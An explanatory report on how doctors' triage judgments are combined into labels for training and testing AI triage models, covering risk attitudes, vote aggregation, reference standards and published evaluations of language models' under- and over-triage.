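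Skill may matter less in triage from short messages than in reading X-rays, because more of the disagreement will be about facts the message leaves out.

### Risk questionnaires and hospital admissions

Other researchers have given emergency physicians questionnaires about risk and compared the scores with how many patients each physician admitted. *Triage decisions for emergency department patients with chest pain* (Pearson, Goldman and Orav, 1995) reports one such study, done at a teaching hospital in 1990 and 1991. Physicians who scored as risk seekers admitted 31% of their patients with chest pain, those in the middle admitted 44%, and risk avoiders admitted 53%. After adjustment for clinical differences, the odds of admission were about half as high with a risk seeker as with a physician in the middle, and nearly twice as high with a risk avoider.

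The extra admissions had no visible benefit, but the study was too small to rule one out. Of the 92 patients whom the risk seekers sent home, 91 were alive four to six weeks later and one was lost to follow-up. Of the 66 whom the risk avoiders sent home, 64 were alive, one had died of heart disease, and one was lost to follow-up.

*The effect of physician risk tolerance* (Pines, Isserman and colleagues, 2010) found a smaller difference among 31 physicians who saw 2,872 patients with chest pain. The most risk-averse quarter admitted 78% of their patients, and the least risk-averse quarter 68%. Each quarter contained only about eight physicians, so a few of them could account for much of the gap. Fear of malpractice, measured on a separate scale, had no clear link with admissions.

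The largest of these studies found almost no effect. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024) linked questionnaires from 691 Massachusetts clinicians to 392,676 visits in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*. Admission rates ranged from 36% at the 25th percentile of clinicians to 48% at the 75th. But risk tolerance had a correlation of only −0.09 with how many more or fewer patients than expected a clinician admitted, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how clinicians ranked. Three other scales, including fear of malpractice and stress from uncertainty, had no significant link to admissions.

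Smulowitz and colleagues also checked whether clinicians who admitted unusually many patients with one condition did the same for other conditions. The consistency was weak, between 0.09 and 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. General caution should have produced more consistent behaviour. But the clinicians answered the questionnaires three to five years after the visits, and some may have given answers they thought their colleagues would approve of.

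Another possibility is that cautious clinicians order more tests and can then safely send patients home. A doctor who labels a written case can't order a test, so risk attitude could affect triage labels more than it affects admissions.

Telling everyone the risk isolates risk attitude more directly. In *Admission Decisions in Emergency Department Chest Pain Patients at Low Risk* (Davis, Keerbs and colleagues, 1996), 31 trainee physicians and 89 patients with chest pain considered the same imaginary patient, who had a 5% chance of a heart attack. The risk of death or disability was 1% after going home and 0.2% after admission, so admitting 125 such patients would prevent one death or disability. Two of the physicians (6%) chose to send the patient home, compared with 28 of the patients (31%).

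Nearly all the physicians agreed once they had the same numbers. This suggests that much of the disagreement among doctors in ordinary cases is about how large the risk is. But the evidence is weak, because a single scenario can't rule out differences in attitude toward risk. These physicians might all have admitted a patient with a 1% risk and divided evenly over one with a 0.3% risk.

None of these studies measured how much each cause contributes to disagreement on a labelling panel. But they give reason to doubt that the doctors who send more patients differ from their colleagues mainly in risk attitude, as the names "risk-averse" and "risk-tolerant" suggest.

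### Another meaning of risk aversion

The terms "averse" and "tolerant" have a second problem. Hasan and colleagues cite *Risk attitudes in medical decisions for others* (Arrieta, Garcia Prado and colleagues, 2017) for them, but that paper uses "risk aversion" as economists do, to mean a dislike of widely spread outcomes.

In that experiment, 257 students in Valencia played the role of a doctor choosing between two treatments. In one version, treatment A gave the patient 16 or 12 more years of life, and treatment B gave 39 or 4. The chance of the better result was the same for both treatments and rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. At 30%, A gives an average of 13.2 years and B gives 14.5:

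A: 0.30 × 16 + 0.70 × 12 = 13.2

B: 0.30 × 39 + 0.70 × 4 = 14.5

A doctor who cared only about the average number of years would choose B, but a sufficiently risk-averse doctor would choose A, giving up 1.3 years on average to avoid the possibility of only four years.

The students were risk-averse on average in all three situations Arrieta and colleagues tested: years of healthy life, months of life with a terminal illness, and hours of pain relief after surgery. They were most risk-averse about pain relief, and students of medicine and other health subjects were more risk-averse than the rest. If practising doctors are similar, a triage panel's caution may depend on the complaint, which is another reason not to use the same rounding rule for every complaint.

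A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is as bad as 20 needless trips may be minimising average harm without being risk-averse in this sense. The two attitudes can lead to different decisions. If a frail patient has a small chance of catching a serious infection in hospital, a doctor who dislikes a wide spread of possible outcomes might prefer to keep the patient at home. Arrieta and colleagues mention a similar ambiguity with painkillers, where a risk-averse doctor might prescribe stronger ones to avoid pain or weaker ones to avoid side effects. Stating how many needless trips are as bad as one miss gives a hospital more information than the label "risk-averse".

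### When a unanimous vote hides a disagreement

Because each vote combines a belief with a risk attitude, even a unanimous panel can be misleading. Suppose three doctors read the same message and estimate the chance that the patient needs hospital care:

| Doctor | Chance of needing care | A miss is as bad as | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 30 needless trips | 3.2% | Home |
| Y | 20% | 3 needless trips | 25% | Home |
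| Z | 5% | 12 needless trips | 7.7% | Home |
| Average | 9% | 15 needless trips | 6.3% | Send |

Every doctor voted "home", so every rule for combining the votes gives "home". But if we average the doctors' beliefs and values separately, the risk is 9%, which is above the threshold of 1/(1 + 15), or about 6.3%, so the patient should go to hospital.

X and Y agree on "home" for conflicting reasons. X greatly fears a miss but thinks the patient is probably fine, while Y is worried about the patient but more willing to accept a miss. If a discussion convinced all three doctors that the risk was 9%, X and Z would vote to send the patient and only Y would vote for home.

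Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group can form its beliefs from its members' beliefs and its values from their values, then choose the option with the best expected result. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose one option when every member prefers another. They proved that only a "dictatorial" procedure, in which the group takes all its beliefs from one member, meets these conditions.

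The usual reply is that groups shouldn't always follow a unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Their chances can't both be that high, so their agreement is a poor reason for anyone else to approve of the duel. They call such agreement spurious unanimity. They require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree about the probabilities involved, and prove that the group's beliefs and values must then each be weighted sums of its members'.

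*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) describes a court that awards damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each of the three judges doubts a different one of these points, so all three would reject the claim even though each point has majority support. Nehring argues that unanimity should carry great weight when a group's members pursue their own interests, but much less when they share responsibility for a decision. Doctors who label cases are more like the judges, because the patients bear the consequences.

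Unanimous votes can also hide how strong the evidence is. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) cites a result by Sobel that the best action for a group may differ from the one every member recommends. For example, if three doctors examine a patient and each notices a different mild warning sign, all three might recommend staying home, although the signs together justify sending the patient for care. This matters less when the doctors read the same short message, because they mostly share the same evidence. The paper also shows that a group can reasonably follow a unanimous recommendation if it doesn't know how much its members' information overlaps and wants to guard against the worst case.

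### Why averaging the doctors' values is hard

Averaging beliefs and values separately doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the result can depend on the unit of harm. The table above counts a needless trip as one unit for every doctor. If a miss is the unit instead, the doctors value a needless trip at 1/30, 1/3 and 1/12, with an average of 0.15. The expected harms become:

Home: 0.09 × 1 = 0.09

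Send: 0.91 × 0.15 = 0.14

The averages now favour home, although none of the doctors has changed their mind about anything.

How we average the beliefs matters too. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group must combine its members' probabilities geometrically, by multiplying instead of adding them, to update its beliefs consistently as evidence arrives. With equal weights, this gives about 6.1% for the patient in the table, just below the 6.3% threshold, so the patient stays home even when a needless trip is the unit.

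Developers can check a risk estimate against what later happens to patients, and they can replace an averaging method that gives poor estimates. They can't use patient outcomes to determine whether a miss is as bad as 3 needless trips or 30. This is a good reason to use the panel for risk estimates and to decide separately how many needless trips should count as much as one miss.

### Asking for a probability and a recommendation

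A developer could ask each doctor how likely the patient is to need hospital care and, separately, what they would recommend. The developer would train the model on the probabilities, and compare them with the recommendations to infer each doctor's risk attitude. A doctor who usually recommends hospital for patients whose probability they put above 10%, and staying home for the others, has a threshold of about 10%. If the doctors on a panel have similar thresholds but still recommend different levels of care, most of their disagreement is about how likely the patient is to need hospital care.

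The question has to name an event and a period, such as "Of 100 people who sent this message, how many would need hospital treatment within three days?" Previous studies have come close to asking this. Swaminathan and colleagues had doctors rate their confidence in both the diagnosis and the triage level from 0 to 100%, but this doesn't measure the need for hospital care, because a doctor can be certain that a patient is having a flare-up and that it's mild. The COVID-19 ratings in the study by Hasan and colleagues don't measure that need either.

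Doctors may also give poor estimates. A doctor who has already decided to send a patient might overstate the risk to justify the decision, and the label would then reflect the doctor's caution again. Small risks are especially hard to estimate because few people can reliably tell 1% from 3%, and that difference can decide the recommendation. The developer could correct for consistent overestimates by checking what happened to some of the patients.

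An easier check is to tell the doctors the risk for each case in a sample, as Davis and colleagues did, and ask only for a recommendation. Any remaining disagreement is mostly about values. The stated risks should range from very low to high, so that some fall near each doctor's threshold.

### The labelling doctors and the developer

If nobody deliberately chooses a risk attitude, the doctors' votes set one and the developer's rounding rule changes it. There is a case for leaving the choice to the doctors, because they know the illnesses, they have seen what happens when one is missed, and hospitals already trust them with such decisions. But a labelling panel may have only three doctors, chosen because they were available, and they may be cautious partly to protect themselves.

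Brooker, Hastings and colleagues (2015), in *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates*, asked emergency physicians about 259 patients they had just decided to admit with a possible heart problem. The physicians said they wouldn't have admitted 30% of them if there had been no legal risk, or 29% if a miss rate of 1% to 2% had been accepted. The questions were hypothetical, and the physicians might have acted differently in practice. But if similar fears affect triage labels, a model trained on those labels will reproduce caution that the doctors consider medically unnecessary.

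The developer knows most about the model's errors and can show how many misses and needless referrals each threshold would produce. But developers' incentives can push the threshold either way. A developer who wants a high F1 may choose tolerant labels, as the COVID-19 study shows. One who fears lawsuits may choose very cautious labels, because a missed patient can sue, while over-triage mostly burdens hospitals and other patients.

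Developers can also leave the risk attitude open. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 medical triage scenarios to test whether a prompt could change how a language model decides. Eight of the scenarios were about risk aversion, and the others covered attributes such as fairness and sticking to protocol. Each prompt defined an attribute and asked for a high or low level of it. In the best version, the researchers collected five answers at the requested level and five at the opposite level, then scored each choice by adding its votes from the first set and subtracting its votes from the second.

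With this method, Llama 2 13B made the intended choice 83% of the time for high levels and 86% for low levels, averaged over the six attributes. Without instructions, it did so about half the time. Risk aversion was one of the two hardest attributes to control. Llama 2 is several generations old, so current models would probably follow such prompts more reliably.

A prompt like this lets a hospital change the model's caution without retraining it, but "high risk aversion" doesn't specify how many needless referrals the model will make for each miss it avoids. Hu and colleagues also define risk aversion as a preference for a narrower range of outcomes, so the setting could sometimes make a model keep patients at home. A hospital would have to measure the misses and needless referrals at each setting before choosing one.

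### Hospitals and patients

Hospitals know how many patients they can treat and what a needless referral displaces. They can also monitor a tool after introducing it and change the threshold if it causes harm. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, by Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, discusses a case where this monitoring was important. The Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), developed in Singapore, uses machine learning to estimate the risk of death for patients arriving at an emergency department. It had predicted well in two studies of past patients, but the researchers decided that a randomised trial before its introduction wasn't feasible, because the tool's interaction with clinicians' judgement made a blinded comparison difficult.

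They considered evaluating SERP during use instead, and Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues argue that this is ethically appropriate. The question in their subtitle is how much risk is reasonable "in an already risky world". Ordinary triage also misses patients, so a tool can carry some risk and still be an improvement. The same reasoning supports letting hospitals adjust the threshold, provided they record the results and act on them.

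The danger is that a crowded hospital may raise the threshold until referrals match the number of beds. This may be defensible when there is no more room, but patients should be able to find out that it has happened. When people use a triage app at home, there may be no hospital in charge, so the health service or insurer that provides the app would make the choice.

Patients have the strongest claim to choose the risk attitude in one respect, because they suffer the harm of a miss. Doctors already let competent patients refuse treatment, and a patient who accepts a 1% risk to go home is making a similar choice. In the study by Davis and colleagues, patients were about five times as likely as physicians to choose going home. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Only 49% of the patients correctly identified the risks they had just been told, but among participants who did, 43% of patients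 and 3% of physicians chose home.

Patients also differ widely from one another. In *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings*, Harris, Lohse and colleagues (2025) questioned 338 staff, patients and carers in British acute care. Participants repeatedly chose between a treatment that guaranteed 70 healthy days and one that gave either 20 days or a larger number, which rose from 110 to 200. Of the participants, 36.4% took the guaranteed treatment every time, even when the alternative offered equal chances of 20 and 200 days, an average of 110. Another 10.9% always took the gamble. Among patients and carers aged 65 or over, the most common pattern was to gamble every time (27.3%).

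No single threshold can suit all of these people, but asking each patient for their own doesn't work well either. Chen, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Patient Tolerance for Future Adverse Events*, asked emergency patients with chest pain how high the risk would have to be before they preferred admission. The average answer was 1 in 233 when the researchers presented risks as percentages and 1 in 2,425 when they used frequencies such as "1 in 1,000". The first risk patients saw also affected their answers. The researchers conclude that the method doesn't find a stable preference.

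Patients' choices also affect other people, because a needless visit delays someone else's care. A practical compromise is to use a common threshold and involve the patient when the estimated risk is close to it. Harris and colleagues found that acutely ill people, including some who weren't confident with numbers, could take part in structured discussions of risk. An app could state the estimated risk and explain both options, as long as it still firmly tells patients to get help in clear emergencies.

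### Regulators and the law

A regulator or professional body could set one maximum miss rate for everyone. This limit would be public and would stop hospitals from quietly lowering their standards. It could also reduce defensive medicine, if the physicians questioned by Brooker and colleagues correctly predicted how they would respond to an accepted miss rate. But a national limit can't account for how full a particular hospital is. The most defensible arrangement is probably for a public body to set the maximum miss rate for dangerous conditions and for each hospital to choose a threshold that stays within it. Developers would then have to supply a model with an adjustable threshold and report its errors at each setting.

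The European Union's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk in Annex III. An app that advises people at home may fall outside that entry, but it can still be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Article 10 requires suitable data practices for high-risk systems, including for annotation, labelling and aggregation. It also covers developers' assumptions about what their data measure, such as the assumption that an average of doctors' votes measures urgency. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but the Act doesn't set a permitted rate of under-triage.

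The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so developers should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

In draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked developers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If the standard comes from clinicians' judgements, developers should also describe how many clinicians took part, how their answers were combined or adjudicated, and how much the clinicians varied. Such guidance isn't legally binding. A developer who followed it would have to disclose a rule such as rounding up, but the FDA didn't specifically ask for the cost ratio that the rule implies.

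## What a triage model should be tested against

A hospital choosing a threshold needs to know how many patients a model will miss and how many it will refer needlessly. Both numbers depend on the reference standard, which in triage is usually another set of doctors' opinions.

### Testing a model on its own labelling rule

If a developer makes the training labels and the test labels with the same rule, the test measures how well the model has learned the rule. It can't show whether the rule is a good one. Suppose three doctors each decide whether to send 100 patients for care. No doctor would send 60 of the patients, one doctor would send 15, two would send 10, and all three would send the other 15. Three models each learn one version of the labels perfectly:

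| Model trained on | Patients sent | Accuracy on its own labels | Accuracy on majority labels | Missed, by majority labels | Needless, by majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels rounded up | 40 | 100% | 85% | 0 | 15 |
| Majority labels | 25 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Labels rounded down | 15 | 100% | 90% | 10 | 0 |

Every model scores perfectly on its own labels, even though one sends more than twice as many patients as another. The scores in the COVID-19 study have the same problem.

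Training and testing a model on routine practice is circular in a similar way. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* trained a model on 117,247 records from one children's hospital, labeled with the levels that triage nurses had assigned, and tested it on 353 records from the same hospital, labeled the same way. The paper says that this measures agreement with routine practice, not clinical correctness. It also cites a study in which staff assigned the correct level in only 34.1% of children's emergency visits. If the nurses at this hospital were no more accurate, a model that copied them perfectly would score perfectly on the test but assign the wrong level to about two in three children.

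### One reference for every model

Testing every model against the same reference makes the scores comparable, but the reference can still favour one model. In the table, the model trained on majority labels scores highest partly because the reference labels are also set by majority. If the reference labels were rounded up instead, the first model would score highest, with 100% against 85% for the second and 75% for the third. A fairer reference comes from a source none of the models learned from, such as a separate panel that discusses its disagreements.

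*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, a Cambridge study, found that which model ranks first can depend on whether the test labels come from the images or the written reports. Two radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays without seeing the reports, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without seeing the images. The researchers then ranked many models by AUC against each set of labels.

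For atelectasis, the model that came first on the report labels came ninth on the image labels. For consolidation, the model that came first on the image labels came 13th on the report labels. The ranking for fluid around the lungs hardly changed, and the two sets of labels also agreed best on this finding.

Neither set of labels is simply wrong, because the radiologist who wrote a report often knew the patient's history, while the image labels record what someone can see without it. Triage developers similarly have to choose whether to test a model against doctors who read only the patient's message or doctors who also see examination findings and test results. Comparing it with doctors who read only the message is fairer to a model that receives nothing else, but the judgments of doctors with more information are closer to what the patient needed.

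The Cambridge rankings changed because the labels came from different material, not because of how the researchers merged the two radiologists' answers. But they also compared merging rules, using the senior radiologist's decisions as the standard. The figures are weighted kappas:

| Rule for merging two radiologists' labels | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if either says positive | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |
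| Positive only if both say positive | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 0.23 | 0.60 |

A simple majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two people, so the researchers labeled every such case "uncertain". When they counted "uncertain" as a disagreement with the senior radiologist, kappa for atelectasis fell to 0.14.

For these two findings, the senior radiologist apparently sided most often with whichever colleague had reported something. Counting a finding as present if either colleague reported it therefore came close to full adjudication with almost no extra work. The researchers then used this rule for 735 X-rays from another hospital, for which they had no decisions from a senior radiologist. A triage developer could similarly have a senior doctor settle a sample of disputed cases, find the fixed rule that best matches those decisions, and apply it to the rest. The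 best rule for triage might be different.

### A range of acceptable levels

Another approach is to accept more than one answer. Babylon Health, a British company with a symptom-checking app, did this in an early and widely publicised evaluation, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018). GPs played the patients in 100 written cases, and each patient consulted Babylon's system and up to four doctors. An independent doctor then named the least and most urgent acceptable advice for each case, on a six-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

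Razzaki and colleagues called advice "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the minimum, and "appropriate" if it fell within the range. Babylon's system scored 97.0% for safety and 90.0% for appropriateness, while seven doctors averaged 93.1% and 90.5%. Subtracting these figures gives both error rates:

| | Not urgent enough | Within the range | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon's system | 3.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
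| Average of seven doctors | 6.9% | 90.5% | 2.6% |

Babylon's system and the doctors gave unacceptable advice about equally often, but the system's errors were more cautious. This may reflect a different threshold more than greater skill, since a system that told everyone to call an ambulance would have scored 100% for safety. Babylon's system chose the advice with the lowest expected harm, including a penalty for over-triage, so changing that penalty would have changed its safety score.

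Ten of the thirteen authors worked for Babylon, some of the GPs playing patients were also employees, and the company had not yet released the version it tested. Later in 2018, Fraser, Coiera and Wong argued in *The Lancet* that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system would outperform doctors in realistic use, partly because doctors had played the patients. One person set the range, and when three of Babylon's own GPs set it instead, both the system and the doctors scored lower.

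A range can also be one-sided. Heerschap and colleagues counted an answer as acceptable if it matched the reference level or was one level more urgent. This raised the better tool's score from 57.5% to 86.1%, and the other tool's from 42.8% to 67.2%. The measure doesn't penalise over-triage by one level. In the 40 written cases they used for other tests, a program that always answered "level 2" would be exactly right for 30% of patients and acceptable for 67.5%.

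Ranges suit cases where experts would accept either of two answers. They work badly if a developer uses them to avoid deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance, so a report that uses a range should give its width and the number of answers above and below it.

### Scoring clear and disputed cases separately

A developer can also score cases against a single correct answer where doctors agree and score the others differently. *AcuityBench* does this with 914 cases from five public collections, including forum posts, written vignettes and conversations with AI. Its four levels of urgency are monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department now.

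The researchers kept the original labels for 247 cases. For the other 667, five emergency physicians from a group of 20 rated each case independently. A physician could choose one level, choose two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable, or vote to remove the case. The label is the median rating. When one physician voted to remove a case, four ratings remained, and the middle two sometimes differed. If a two-level label lay exactly halfway between those two ratings, the researchers used it. Otherwise they used the more urgent rating, so most of these ties made the label more urgent.

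To separate clear cases from disputed ones, the researchers squared the number of levels between each pair of ratings and averaged the results:

- If three physicians say "24 to 48 hours" and two say "emergency department", six of the ten pairs differ by one level. The average is 6 × 1 / 10 = 0.6.
- If four say "24 to 48 hours" and one says "monitor at home", four pairs differ by two levels. The average is 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6.

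An average above 0.75 makes a case ambiguous. The first case therefore counts as a consensus, although two of its five physicians wanted the patient in an emergency department immediately. A case cannot be ambiguous if its physicians differ by only one level, so in all 217 ambiguous cases the highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart.

This left 450 of the physician-rated cases in the consensus group, and adding the 247 original labels brought the group to 697. Agreement was 0.863 on those 450 cases, 0.041 on the 217 ambiguous ones, and 0.545 across all 667. The gap between the first two figures is large partly because the researchers sorted the cases by agreement.

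They measured accuracy on the 527 consensus cases with a single level as the label. Each of twelve models answered five times, and its most common answer counted. In one version of the test, the model chose a level. In the other, it replied as it would to a user, and a second AI model judged how urgent the advice was. These are five of the twelve:

| Model | Chosen level: exact | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Conversation: exact | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
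|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 chose the exact triage level about equally often, but GPT-5-mini under-triaged nearly twice as many cases. Accuracy also depended on the mix of cases. Half of the 527 cases were emergencies, and every model's accuracy fell when the researchers gave the four levels equal weight. They ran the models in April 2026, and newer ones may do better.

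For the ambiguous cases, no model's five answers came close to matching the spread of the physicians' ratings. Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped, but more than half of the pooled answers still agreed on one level in 91.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the physicians' ratings. The pooled answers were also about a third of a level more urgent on average than the physicians' ratings.

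Part of this gap exists because the researchers chose cases on which physicians disagreed. A model's repeated answers also don't directly estimate how doctors would vote. A model trained on every doctor's answer could estimate this directly, and a test like this one could check the estimate.

The median is of doubtful use as a reference for such cases. The researchers gave 20 of them, all with ratings spanning the whole scale, to another emergency physician, who agreed with the panel's median in only six. The physician agreed in ten cases with the level GPT-5.4 had chosen after seeing the panel's ratings. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose cases where seeing the ratings had changed GPT-5.4's answer.

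The physician still rated GPT-5.4 at least 4 out of 5 for identifying the main uncertainty in all 20 cases. In one case, someone had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. The physician and GPT-5.4 both thought the advice depended on whether the difference in pupils was new, but the physician chose the emergency department and GPT-5.4 chose home. They may have disagreed about how likely a bleed was or about how much risk to accept. Scoring against a single reference level marks one of them wrong without showing which kind of disagreement it was.

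The remote-monitoring study dropped its three-way splits. Scoring disputed cases separately is better, but the main score then covers only the easier cases, and the developer decides which cases count as easier.

### Ranking patients and setting thresholds

A model can rank patients correctly by urgency and still assign many of them the wrong level. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two abilities in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. Microsoft, which makes a consumer health chatbot, employed two of the authors and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

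The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write 112 psychiatric cases, each meant to fit one of four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate assessment. A psychiatrist checked every case. Fifty clinicians, few of them known to be psychiatrists, then rated the cases, and each case received five to eight ratings. Sixty-two cases were "clear", meaning that at least 75% of their ratings agreed. Another 48 were "edge" cases, meaning that all their ratings, or all but one, fell within two neighbouring levels, and either level counted as correct. The researchers left the other two cases out of this analysis.

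This gave them two references, and the choice between them affected the results:

| Reference | Emergencies under-triaged | Share of errors that were too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Level the case was written to fit | 23 of 415 (5.5%) | 763 of 786 (97.1%) |
| Level chosen by at least 75% of clinicians | 35 of 430 (8.1%) | 214 of 251 (85.3%) |

The chatbots look less over-cautious when judged against the clinicians' ratings, partly because the clinicians considered some cases more urgent than the researchers had intended. Of eleven clear cases written to need assessment within a week, clinicians rated five as needing it within 24 to 48 hours.

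Accepting either level also hides errors near the top of the scale. All 15 chatbots scored 100% on cases that clinicians split between "24 to 48 hours" and "immediate". A chatbot could have gotten that score by telling all of these people to wait a day, even though some clinicians thought they needed help immediately.

Missed emergencies were concentrated in a few cases. Of the 23 misses, seven involved one person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe alone. The chatbots often detected how badly someone was deteriorating but recommended a slower assessment because there was no suicidal intent or violence.

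To study the chatbots' thresholds, the researchers first measured how well each chatbot ordered the cases, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly. This correlation ranged only from 0.79 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, and the two were only weakly related. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each chatbot places a case on a scale of urgency and uses three cut-offs to divide the scale into four levels. Giving each chatbot its own cut-offs improved the fit greatly. Letting some chatbots tell cases apart better than others improved it little.

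Finally, they relabelled each chatbot's answers without changing their order. Suppose a chatbot recommends "within a week" for every routine case, "24 to 48 hours" for every case that can wait a week, and "immediate" for anything more urgent. With equal numbers of cases at each level, it is right 25% of the time. If a developer reads its "within a week" as "routine" and its "24 to 48 hours" as "within a week", accuracy rises to 75%. Relabelling can't separate the two most urgent levels, because the chatbot gives them the same answer.

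Weilnhammer and colleagues chose the best relabelling for each chatbot using one set of messages, then applied it to new messages that another AI model had written about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies than before. This is good evidence that many of the errors came from misplaced thresholds, but both sets of messages described the same 112 cases, so it doesn't show that the corrections would work for new patients.

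A developer can easily move a badly placed threshold, but a model that doesn't reliably rank sicker patients higher needs better data or better training. A single accuracy score doesn't show which problem a model has.

### ChatGPT Health and the format of the answer

The results of the most prominent triage test of 2026 also depended heavily on how the researchers chose and scored the cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in January, soon after its launch. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and gender. They reported that the tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

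Three physicians had rated each vignette independently and then settled on a reference by consensus, drawing on clinical guidelines. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half had two neighbouring levels that both counted. The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers, and all 64 come from just two medical scenarios:

| Scenario | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
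| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic tear | 0 of 128 |

The researchers tested the last four scenarios separately and left them out of the headline rate. Including them would give 33 of 192, or 17%. The asthma result is still worrying, but neither percentage estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers chose the scenarios and 16 versions of one vignette aren't 16 independent patients.

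The headline rate also leaves out twelve scenarios where the physicians accepted either "24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department", including possible appendicitis and a suspected blood clot in the leg. The tool scored 99.5% on these. If the panel had accepted only "emergency department", the same answers could have produced a very different under-triage rate.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object to the form of the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the tool choose one of four letters, and told it to use only the information in the message and to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. Real users rarely do this. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, summarise that paper's results. On the asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models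 were right 0% to 24% of the time when they had to choose a letter, and 100% of the time when they could answer freely. Two Claude models were no less accurate when they had to choose a letter. Across all the cases, natural conversation had a much smaller advantage (70.1% against 63.6%).

The later paper shows that free text doesn't always help. It tested three small open models on the same 60 cases, with and without the instruction to choose a letter. Answering freely raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for one model but lowered it by 10.0 and 6.7 points for the other two, though the 6.7-point drop could easily be chance. A possible emergency could be detected from the models' internal activity almost equally well in both formats, but the signal was weaker just before the model chose its letter. This suggests that the format affects how a model turns its assessment into an answer more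 than it affects the assessment itself.

*AcuityBench* found the opposite danger. All twelve of its models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation. When a model's levels differed between the two formats, the conversational answer was the less urgent one 91% of the time. The models often suggested calling a doctor first and mentioned the emergency department only later. In the psychiatric study, by contrast, replacing the list of levels with a request for one sentence of advice hardly changed the share of emergencies recognised (94.4% with the list, 96.2% without).

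A developer should therefore test the product in the form that patients will use. But if the product replies in free text, someone has to decide how urgent its advice is before it can be scored, and people disagree about this too. When two *AcuityBench* researchers labelled the urgency of the same replies, they agreed on 73.3% of those they could both label. Some advice has no single urgency level, such as telling a patient to go to hospital only if their blood pressure exceeds a certain figure.

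### What later happened to the patients

Testing a model against patient outcomes avoids relying on a panel's opinion, but the care patients receive changes those outcomes. Better treatment can therefore lower the score of a model that correctly picks out the sickest patients. Suppose doctors send the 100 sickest of 1,000 patients to hospital. Without treatment, 20 of the 100 would die, but treatment reduces this to four. Of the 900 who stay at home, nine die. A model that picks the same 100 patients finds only four of the 13 who die, a recall of 31%. Without treatment, the same choices would have found 20 of 29, or 69%.

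A developer can instead count the treatment patients turned out to need, such as an emergency operation. This is closer to the purpose of triage, and the Californian study of high-risk conditions used a version of it. But patients have to reach a hospital to have an operation, so the count may miss anyone wrongly kept at home. Hospital admission is an even weaker measure, because it is another doctor's decision and depends partly on how cautious that doctor is.

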